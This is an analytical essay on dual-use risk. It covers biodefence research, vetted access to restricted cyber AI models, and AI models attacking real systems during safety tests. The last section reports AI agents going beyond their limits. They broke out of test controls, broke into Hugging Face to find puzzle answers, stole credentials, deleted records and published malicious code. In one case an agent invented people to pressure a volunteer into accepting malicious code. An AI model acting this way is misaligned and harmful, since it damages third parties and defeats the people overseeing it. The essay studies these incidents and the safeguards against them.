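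The test also compares the expansion with doing nothing, rather than with other ways the government could have spent the money. In 2010 the Scientists Working Group on Biological and Chemical Weapons called for public health services that could respond to all infectious diseases, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Urge Balanced Approach in Response to Government Report* (2010). *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* also argues that preparing separately for natural and deliberate outbreaks is inefficient, and that diseases with a greater impact remain underfunded. The Bundibugyo trial gives this view some support. Only 21 per cent of its patients were dying, compared with about 50 per cent in the wider outbreak, and the investigators partly credit ordinary care and monitoring. The trial's patients may have differed in other ways, but better basic care doesn't require new access to live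 virus outside the outbreak area.

### How rival states see defensive work

A defence programme could also raise p by making other countries more interested in biological weapons. Research on how a pathogen might be used as a weapon requires much of the same knowledge whether the aim is to stop an attack or carry one out. Other governments cannot see the aim, so they may judge the programme by what it could do. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe and their response leaves everyone worse off.

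The best-known example became public on 4 September 2001, when the *New York Times* revealed three secret US projects. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, describes them:

- **Clear Vision**, for the CIA, built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet.
- **Bacchus**, for the Defense Department, built a mock production plant to find out whether someone could make anthrax with ordinary commercial equipment.
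- **Jefferson**, for the Defense Intelligence Agency, was a plan to recreate an altered Russian strain of anthrax and test whether the US vaccine worked against it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, lets states keep biological agents for protective purposes. It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver those agents for hostile use, with no exception for protective purposes. The Bush administration said all three projects were legal because they were defensive. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark thought Clear Vision was the most likely to have broken the treaty. James Leonard, who had led the US negotiations on the treaty, said it was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Enemark considered Jefferson easier to defend because it responded to a strain that Russian scientists had already described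 in print.

The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the convention make to reassure one another. Tucker argued that this damaged US credibility, and that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same. The month before the newspaper story, the administration had also rejected a plan for mandatory declarations and inspections under the convention, partly because it worried that inspectors might learn about secret defensive work.

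Evidence about the projects is limited, because Enemark could find only one public source, the team of journalists who broke the story. The projects began before the anthrax letters, so the later expansion did not cause them. That expansion did lead to a new centre at Fort Detrick for studying biological threats. The centre's plans in 2004 included genetic engineering and ways of delivering an agent, although a homeland security official said it would not make pathogens more dangerous just to answer "what-if" questions.

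There is good evidence that governments are suspicious of one another's defensive research. In 2005 the US State Department accused China of keeping part of an offensive programme, citing Chinese military scientists' published work on airborne bacteria and viruses. Enemark saw a double standard, because the new US centre planned to study similar subjects. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed President Nixon when he gave up biological weapons in 1969. If a rival distrusts even disarmament, a smaller biodefence programme may do little to reassure it.

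The further claim that American biodefence has led another country to start or expand a weapons programme is still conjecture. Tucker warned that rivals "may decide" to respond with similar work that could later turn offensive, but he named no country that had done so. Enemark concluded that some threat research makes attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately spreading disease. His argument is mainly legal and moral, and he did not show that any attacker or government had changed its behaviour.

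Public accusations are poor evidence of what a rival believes. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention ended without agreement, and when Russia asked the UN Security Council for an investigation that November, only China voted with it. Russia could cite American funding for foreign laboratories, but such propaganda is possible without a real programme. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the false story that American scientists had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick.

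Even a small effect on rivals could change the result of the net-harm test. In the earlier example, if their reaction adds another 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, the defences must cut harm by half instead of a third. Measures against insiders can make this problem worse. Tucker noted that the tighter access rules after 2001 also made biodefence less open, at a time when other countries needed reassurance.

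### Keeping the benefit with less access

The government could reduce the added risk by concentrating the work at fewer sites, and it never established that it needed so many. Scientific American reports that by April 2004 NIH planned to build 20 times as much level-4 space as it had, without assessing how much it needed. NIAID's deputy director said that without such an assessment he could not tell whether NIH needed six times more space or 100 times more.

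Concentrating research in a few laboratories has a drawback, because tests of new drugs and vaccines compete with basic research for the same rooms. Level-4 laboratories can also be slow to add staff, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012). A background investigation can take from three months to two years, and new staff then need many hours of supervised work in a protective suit. A country with very few sites could therefore struggle to expand testing in an emergency. But this argument applies mainly to level-4 laboratories, and the largest growth after 2001 was at level 3.

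Shared testing centres would avoid some of this conflict. A company or university could develop a vaccine without holding the dangerous organism, then send it to a centre for the final animal tests. The centre would need enough spare staff for emergencies, and its own insiders would still be a risk, but far fewer institutions would need to keep the organism.

Safer substitutes make this division of work possible. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* explains that Ervebo contains no live Ebola virus, only a different virus that carries one Ebola protein on its surface. One of the main tests of whether the vaccine has worked, described by Coller and colleagues, measures how well a person's antibodies block the vaccine virus, so it can also be done without Ebola virus. Scientists still had to expose vaccinated monkeys to the real virus. Substitutes that are harmless by design are also safer than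 dangerous organisms that someone has tried to kill, some of which may survive, as the live anthrax shipments from Dugway showed.

A more ambitious change is to develop defences that do not depend on guessing the next agent. O'Leary and colleagues want the government to maintain vaccine and drug technologies that scientists can quickly adapt to a new threat, and factories that make other products between emergencies. This could raise r for many agents at once while keeping d low, because much of the development work needs no dangerous pathogen. An insider would also gain less from knowing which diseases the stockpile covers. Tucker proposed something similar in 2004, partly because other countries could hardly mistake it for weapons work.

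The response to Bundibugyo virus tests how fast adaptable vaccine technology works in practice. Oxford scientists adapted the technology behind their Covid-19 vaccine and gave it to a first volunteer in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Ebola science race*. WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) reports that in November, expert groups recommended adding two vaccines made for the virus to a trial in the Congo. Results from the vaccine trials are unlikely before 2027, and thousands of people will have died by then. Adaptable technology saves time in design, but safety tests, manufacturing and trials still take months unless governments prepare for them in advance.

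Restraint may be the better choice for threat research. Tucker wanted the president to renounce making pathogens more dangerous just to study them, with rare exceptions for strains another country had already developed. He also wanted the United States to declare all its biodefence projects, leaving out sensitive details, and to do more of the work jointly with allies. He thought the country would lose little by giving up these speculative experiments, because scientists are bad at predicting which weapons an enemy will choose. If he was right, the experiments add to the risk from insiders and to rivals' suspicions while contributing very little to defence. The 2026 funding policy moves partly in his direction, although some national security work can get a faster review.

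## Vetted access to restricted AI models

Computer security has the same difficulty as research on pathogens, because defenders and attackers both have to find a weakness before they can repair or exploit it. AI models have become very good at finding weaknesses in software. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic block most of this work for the public but run vetted-access programmes, which give approved users a more capable or less restricted model. These users get hosted access, meaning the model stays on computers run by its provider or a cloud company, and the provider can record how they use it and cut them off.

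### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix these flaws or use them to attack a system that runs the code. Because the two requests can be identical, the company looks at who is asking.

To join OpenAI's cyber defence program, individuals verify their identity online and organisations apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Approved users get fewer refusals. Those who want more access must show that they work in cyber defence, and only the highest tiers get the most permissive models. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage rules, and automated monitors look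 for signs of misuse.

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and the company decided not to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme, launched on 7 April 2026, for selected organisations to use the model defensively. In October the company merged this programme with a separate one for its less capable models, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

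The table shows the tiers each company now offers. The entry conditions for Anthropic's tiers come from Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. Shao (2026) describes OpenAI's in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

| Tier | Who can join | What members can do |
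|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, after an identity check | Respond to incidents, analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only, after a company check and with stronger login security | Attack systems with the owner's permission to test them, although the model still blocks ransomware and physical damage |
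| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations, which Anthropic vets together with the US government | Test critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with very few blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Review code, analyse malware and investigate incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders who need models trained for cyber work | Simulate attacks and develop exploits |

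Anthropic tested its tiers on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Todd, the public model refused the first request every time, and the Defense tier blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team tier blocked none, and 34 succeeded, the same success rate as with no safeguards. OpenAI reported a similar jump on one set of security requests. Its general model complied with 1.5 per cent of requests from the public and 2 per cent from Blue members, while its specialised model complied with 95 per cent from Red members. TechRadar published these numbers in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* but could not verify them. At the upper tiers the blocks would do little to stop a hostile member, so safety depends on choosing members well and noticing when one misbehaves.

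If a member misbehaves, the provider can close the account. A government can also order a provider to cut off access for all users. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to a notice accompanying Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was offering a newer version of Mythos.

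### Who has access, and who pays

In April OpenAI announced it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to company figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. The growth rate is uncertain because the April figure counts teams and the September figure counts organisations and workspaces. For comparison, 230 US institutions were registered to hold select agents at the end of 2024.

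Anthropic's group quadrupled in eight weeks, from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in early June, with the new members spread over more than 15 countries. By comparison, the number of people with CDC approval for select agents took four years to grow by 24 per cent. If every organisation were equally likely to leak access or employ someone who misuses it, that likelihood would have to fall by three-quarters to offset the growth. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, but the company also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

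The member count leaves out some people who benefit from access. OpenAI has a partner programme for vetted security companies that want to use its models to protect their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The person using the model may then be a vetted company's customer whom OpenAI has never checked.

Many of the users are public bodies. According to Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026), OpenAI opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies in April. A source told Axios that these agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI's users also include police forces and defence organisations. NATO's communications agency provides OpenAI's models to the alliance's core institutions, and OpenAI's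 *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector teams through a government cloud service that can handle work under arms export rules (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Booz Allen, a large government and defence contractor, had been using an earlier version of Mythos.

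AI companies have paid for much of the early growth in vetted access, whereas governments paid for the growth of biodefence. OpenAI began with $10 million in credits for cyber defence and in September promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Water systems and electricity grids get priority. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to its first participants, who would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In August it added a $35 million fund to secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

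These subsidies are also a way to win customers. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase business sales. A company that rejects an applicant may lose revenue, so it has a conflict of interest like that of an agency that polices the research it funds. A serious attack by a vetted user would also badly hurt the company's business, so it has a reason to be careful, but the attack may never happen, while rejecting a customer is a certain loss.

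OpenAI and Anthropic initially disagreed about how widely to share access. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that defence should not be reserved for the largest companies, while Anthropic argued for a slower rollout. Baker's argument is strong for hospitals and water utilities, which attackers target and which can rarely afford experts. But Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose software supports many others, and estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fix at one of those partners can protect thousands of smaller organisations that never receive access. As a programme grows, each new member probably adds less defensive benefit but may add just as much risk.

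### What defenders have found and fixed

One of the clearest benefits has been to the security of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla reported in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). This is better evidence than most company claims because Mozilla had to repair the flaws itself, although the total doesn't show how many were serious.

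Seven months later, OpenAI reported that researchers using its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found another 81 Firefox vulnerabilities, all high-severity and previously unknown. They also developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The owners have patched all of these, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*. Some of the 81 flaws may have been in new code, but others had presumably survived the first search, so one search by defenders can still leave flaws for attackers to find.

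Anthropic's headline number is much larger, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by members of Project Glasswing between April and July. It comes from a survey that 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. Whether that is right depends on how much the other members found, and those with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

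False alarms do not seem to explain the large totals. By May, Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had produced 6,202 findings that it rated high or critical. The company and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of them and found that more than 90 per cent were real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches for about 135,000 vulnerabilities, or 7 per cent. The true share is probably higher, since fewer than half of the surveyed organisations disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. Todd reports that it listed 2,736 findings, with 202 of them marked as fixed, also about 7 per cent.

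Searching for vulnerabilities faster than developers can fix them creates lists of open weaknesses that anyone who obtains them could exploit. These lists are the closest thing in cyber defence to a new stock of a pathogen. An employee who copied one would no longer need the model, so closing the employee's account afterwards would not prevent misuse. However, a listed flaw becomes useless to attackers once developers have fixed it and users have installed the fix, whereas a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as someone keeps it alive.

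So far there is little sign that attackers are using the findings. Garrity found that attackers had exploited two of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or its partners. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities in general, roughly the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. These counts exclude flaws that researchers don't know about, and an attacker with a secret list would prefer the ones nobody had announced.

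The benefits also depend on timing. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, defenders gain most from access now, and the programmes will add less risk as attackers get similar tools elsewhere. But Anthropic has an interest in making this prediction because it helps justify its programme, and its main competitors still restrict similar models. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved users, and Google gives only vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon without cyber restrictions. Someone who misuses vetted access in late 2026 may therefore still be doing something they could not easily do otherwise.

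### Access for life scientists

OpenAI runs a smaller scheme for biology. It is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use of the model. Approved users can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the model still blocks requests associated with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1 for life sciences work through trusted access, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains.

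The checks OpenAI lists cover the institution and the project. An institution with good security and a sensible research plan can still employ someone dangerous, as the Army's infectious disease institute apparently did. Such vetting is therefore a weak defence against insiders unless the institution also screens its own staff.

Vetted access is also harder to justify on defensive grounds in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can patch millions of computers soon after a researcher finds a flaw, protecting them from anyone who would have exploited it. When a biologist discovers how a pathogen might evade a vaccine, a better vaccine takes years to develop, and the discovery may help an attacker in the meantime. But refusing access leaves researchers with the standard safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges obstruct some beneficial work. Most of that work has nothing to do with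 weapons, and keeping the strictest blocks in place for everyone is a reasonable compromise.

### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-known failure of vetted access involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They got in through the computer environment of one of Anthropic's contractors, apparently with help from someone employed at a contractor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

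Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. Bloomberg reported no attacks, and the group said it acted out of curiosity. The group had an obvious reason to play down what it had done, so Anthropic's records would be better evidence than the group's account.

If the contractor's employee did help, this was an insider case, in which someone with legitimate access let others in. Even perfect vetting of Project Glasswing's members would not have prevented it, because the weak point was a supplier to Anthropic. Laboratories have a similar problem with maintenance and IT staff.

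The incident also weakens the claim that providers can spot misuse quickly. Outsiders used one of the most closely restricted models in the world for two weeks, and they still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Either the activity did not look suspicious in the logs or nobody had acted on them. Two weeks is still much shorter than the year it took regulators to learn of the infection at Texas A&M, and a provider that keeps good records can reconstruct what the intruders asked for.

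David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the participating companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also thought China must already have got in, but offered no direct evidence. As with the anthrax letters, one event is not enough to estimate a rate. This one is especially unrepresentative because the group talked to journalists about it, whereas a spy or a criminal would have kept quiet.

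### How access to a model differs from access to a pathogen

| | Select agents | Hosted AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves users | The federal government, after an FBI records check | The company, joined by the US government for Anthropic's top tier |
| What overseers can see | Mostly inventories, staff records and occasional inspections | Every request and answer, if the provider keeps them |
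| What remains after access ends | Skills, and any sample the person has taken | Any results the person has saved |
| How an insider can let others in | By removing a sample or bringing someone into the laboratory | By sharing an account or passing on the model's answers |
| How much one person can do | Equipment, space and time limit the work | One person can do the work of a team |
| Whether harmful work looks different | Often not, until a late stage | Often not, because the same request can serve either purpose |

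**Logging** is the biggest advantage of hosted access. Laboratory inventories miss small thefts, but every request to a hosted model goes through the provider's computers, where it can be recorded. This helps only if the provider keeps the records and reviews them. Nobody could read 300 billion tokens a month, so automated systems have to flag suspicious use, and they have the same base-rate problem as tests for identifying dangerous laboratory staff.

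Customers also have good reasons to resist logging. A record of every weakness in a bank's software would be valuable to a thief, and some government work is secret. Anthropic requires all members to allow data retention, but Todd reports that it planned to offer an option without retention later in the autumn. OpenAI warned in April that it might place limits on its most permissive models where it could not see how people used them. A provider that drops retention for its most sensitive customers gives up its best way to investigate them.

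A dispute in the autumn showed how easily monitoring can lose users' trust. OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the members had opted out of data sharing. Security researchers feared that OpenAI would use their work to train competing products. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, later told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse. Researchers who do not believe these assurances may move to a model that nobody monitors.

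Stronger logins can reduce account sharing and theft. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires phishing-resistant login, and OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements when it released GPT-6 Cyber. But a login check cannot stop an approved user from typing in a friend's question and sending back the answer. A stolen account may be more dangerous, because the thief inherits the trust the real user earned and may know how to imitate ordinary security work.

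Companies and governments also know different things about applicants. The FBI can search criminal and terrorism records that are closed to private companies. A company can consider whether a researcher has a history of reporting flaws responsibly, which a federal records check would not cover, and it can refuse people whom no law would bar. Anthropic and the government jointly vet applicants for the company's smallest tier, which combines both kinds of information. For everyone else, the company sets the rules and can change them when it needs customers or when a competitor grants access more freely.

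Scale is the most worrying difference. Anthropic reports that one Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in 12 days, work that Booz Allen estimated would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. If that means four people working for three months, the model multiplied the analyst's output about twentyfold. The estimate comes from a satisfied customer, and the analyst had the source code and permission, which an attacker usually lacks. Even so, a vetted user who turned hostile could look for weaknesses in far more systems than one person could before. The insider model used earlier for pathogens is based on the number of people with access, and for AI it would have to give much more weight to the harm each person could do.

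Providers can limit the scale of use in ways that laboratories cannot. They can cap how much a new member uses, or ask for a second person's approval before the model attacks a live system. GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work. OpenAI also monitors the model itself for rule-breaking, because models have gone beyond their instructions during tests. None of these controls apply once someone has a copy of the model's weights.

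### Measuring misuse by vetted users

Vetted users could be less likely than the public to misuse a model, because the company has checked them and knows who they are. They could also cause more harm overall, because they have better tools and fewer restrictions. A vetted account carries more expected harm than a public one if the harm from each case of misuse rises by a larger factor than the likelihood of misuse falls. For example, if misuse is a tenth as likely but each case is 20 times as harmful, a vetted account carries twice the expected harm of a public one.

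Nobody could estimate f well for laboratories, but AI companies should be able to estimate it for their accounts, because they know how many there are and how long each has been open. They would need to publish the number of confirmed cases of misuse and the number of account-years (one account open for one year) for each tier and for the public. They should count stolen accounts separately, because those reflect login security more than vetting. The time from the start of misuse to its discovery would show how well the monitoring works.

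Even a record of no misuse would be informative if it covered enough account-years. If there were no cases in 10,000 account-years, the true rate would be unlikely to exceed about 3 per 10,000. With no cases in 100,000 account-years, that limit would fall to about 3 per 100,000. A programme with several thousand members would take a few years to reach 10,000 account-years.

A penetration test that is legitimate for a Red Team member would break the rules for an ordinary user, so companies comparing misuse by vetted and public users should count attacks made without the system owner's permission in both groups. Companies also monitor the two groups differently, and if they examine vetted accounts more closely, they will find more misuse there even when the true rates are equal. Reviewers could correct for this by auditing a random sample of sessions from each group without knowing which group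 a session came from. Public users face more blocks, so the figures should include failed attempts as well as successful ones.

It is unclear whether any provider publishes figures like these. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly promote counts of members, vulnerabilities and patches, which come largely from the companies themselves or their partners. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic conceded in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. If the safeguards are that weak, an outside auditor with access to the logs could provide much better evidence about vetted users than another count of the flaws those users have found.

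## Harm done by AI models during safety tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. A tester typically gives the model a mock computer network to break into and switches off the filters that would make it refuse. The results help the company decide who should get the model and what to block. But a model that can attack a mock network can also attack a real one if it can reach one, and several models attacked real networks in 2026.

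Nobody at the companies intended this harm, so these cases are accidents. Like laboratory accidents, they are evidence of weak controls but tell us almost nothing about how many people want to do harm. They are more worrying than a pathogen spill because a model given a hard task may try to get out of its test environment, and more capable models are better at finding a way.

### What went wrong

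The table compares three cases, using the testers' published accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, in an environment built by Irregular, a contractor | AISI |
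| Safeguards switched off | Misuse filters and monitoring of the models' reasoning | Misuse filters and monitoring | Misuse filters |
| Access to real systems | Blocked, but the models got round the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Harm | A break-in at the company Hugging Face | Break-ins at several organisations | Attempts to deceive and attack real people, with no serious harm found |
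| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, when it searched old records | AISI's security team |

OpenAI gave its agents (models that can act on a computer over many steps) a set of difficult security puzzles. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents obtained login credentials, copied four private code repositories and got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

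Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, before the company knew who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

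Restricted access also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters blocked the requests, so the staff used a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme only after the attack.

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs (a run is one attempt at a test). It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. One model got into a company's database, and another published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.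 Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic initially thought these were mostly operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that view. In a fuller assessment published after further experiments, the company reported that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the worst case with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic also revealed that the model that entered the database had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

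AISI ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of its security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

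### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's controls failed gradually, and its staff had several chances to stop the tests before the agents harmed anyone outside the company. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the tests, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

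The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. This is a management problem as much as a technical one, like the unreported infection at Texas A&M.

METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, investigated the agents' behaviour and published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore helps explain the attack but does not cover the decisions staff made in May and June.

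### More testers and contractors

Each outside organisation that tests an unfiltered model creates another opportunity for misunderstanding and for someone to leave a connection open. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check thoroughly that the test environment was sealed, and Anthropic later admitted that its monitoring had especially neglected tests run by other organisations.

On 5 August Meta said that an error by the contractor Irregular had given a Meta model unintended internet access, and that the model had hacked another company (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed source cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). Google has confirmed that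 its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026).

A contractor that works for several developers can repeat one mistake for all of them. Adding laboratories creates a different risk, because each one is another site to secure. Using fewer contractors would leave fewer sites to secure, but each contractor's errors would affect more developers. Those errors would also be easier to fix, since correcting one contractor's procedures could protect every developer that uses it.

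These incidents don't prove that Irregular was more careless than its competitors, because it may have run more tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also uncovered a further case involving an OpenAI model. Keeping all tests in-house would not be enough to prevent such incidents, because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI and AISI was running its own tests.

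### Why the incidents don't give a rate

A rate requires a count of all the tests, including those in which nothing went wrong. The available counts give wildly different answers:

| What was counted | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 122 runs | 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search, 141,006 runs | 6 | about 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, about 481 million transcripts | 7 | about 1 in 69 million |

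AISI counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI also gave every agent internet access, and its runs were not independent because some agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. Anthropic's wider search included training and many tests unrelated to cyberattacks, so its very large total makes the risk of a cyber test look far too small. Anthropic's first search missed the extra incident, which dated from January 2026.

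A useful measure would be the number of incidents per run in which a model had an offensive task, reduced safeguards and a possible route to the internet. If every developer and contractor published its incidents and its number of such runs, outsiders could see whether contractors had a worse record than in-house teams. Without the number of runs, nobody can tell whether doubling the number of test sites would double the number of incidents.

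The timing of the disclosures is also misleading. Most came within a few weeks, but Google's incident dated from May and Anthropic's earliest from January. Companies found more cases partly because OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. Incidents are now known at four developers and a government institute, so it is hard to blame one company's bad practice, but it is still unknown whether they are becoming more common.

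### The case for testing anyway

AISI argues that it exists to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely available. This is a good argument, because a company that never tested its models' ability to attack would have to guess which safeguards they needed, and might first learn from its customers that a model was dangerous. Some of Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so its behaviour without them matters outside tests.

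Most customers, however, get models with safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold under the normal ChatGPT setup. Anthropic says the filters on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July. Some of the harm that the tests did to outsiders would therefore probably not have occurred after an ordinary release.

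Testing also reveals a problem only if someone examines the results. The January incident involved an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but the company did not find it until August, long after releasing the finished model. Its other pre-release checks had not revealed such severe behaviour either. AISI makes a better case for its approach, since it noticed the problem within days and published an account a week later.

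Testers could learn much of this without putting strangers at risk. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

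However, a simulation may not show how a model would behave on the real internet. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might call it a simulation too and do harm there, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Some realistic tests may still be worth running, but the tester would have to watch them closely enough to stop an attack as it begins.

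### What testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Internal tests restarted after a brief pause and external ones after "several weeks", Reuters reported on 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

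- block internet access by default, and check before each test that the block works;
- state which targets and actions the model may and may not use;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- monitor the model continuously and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

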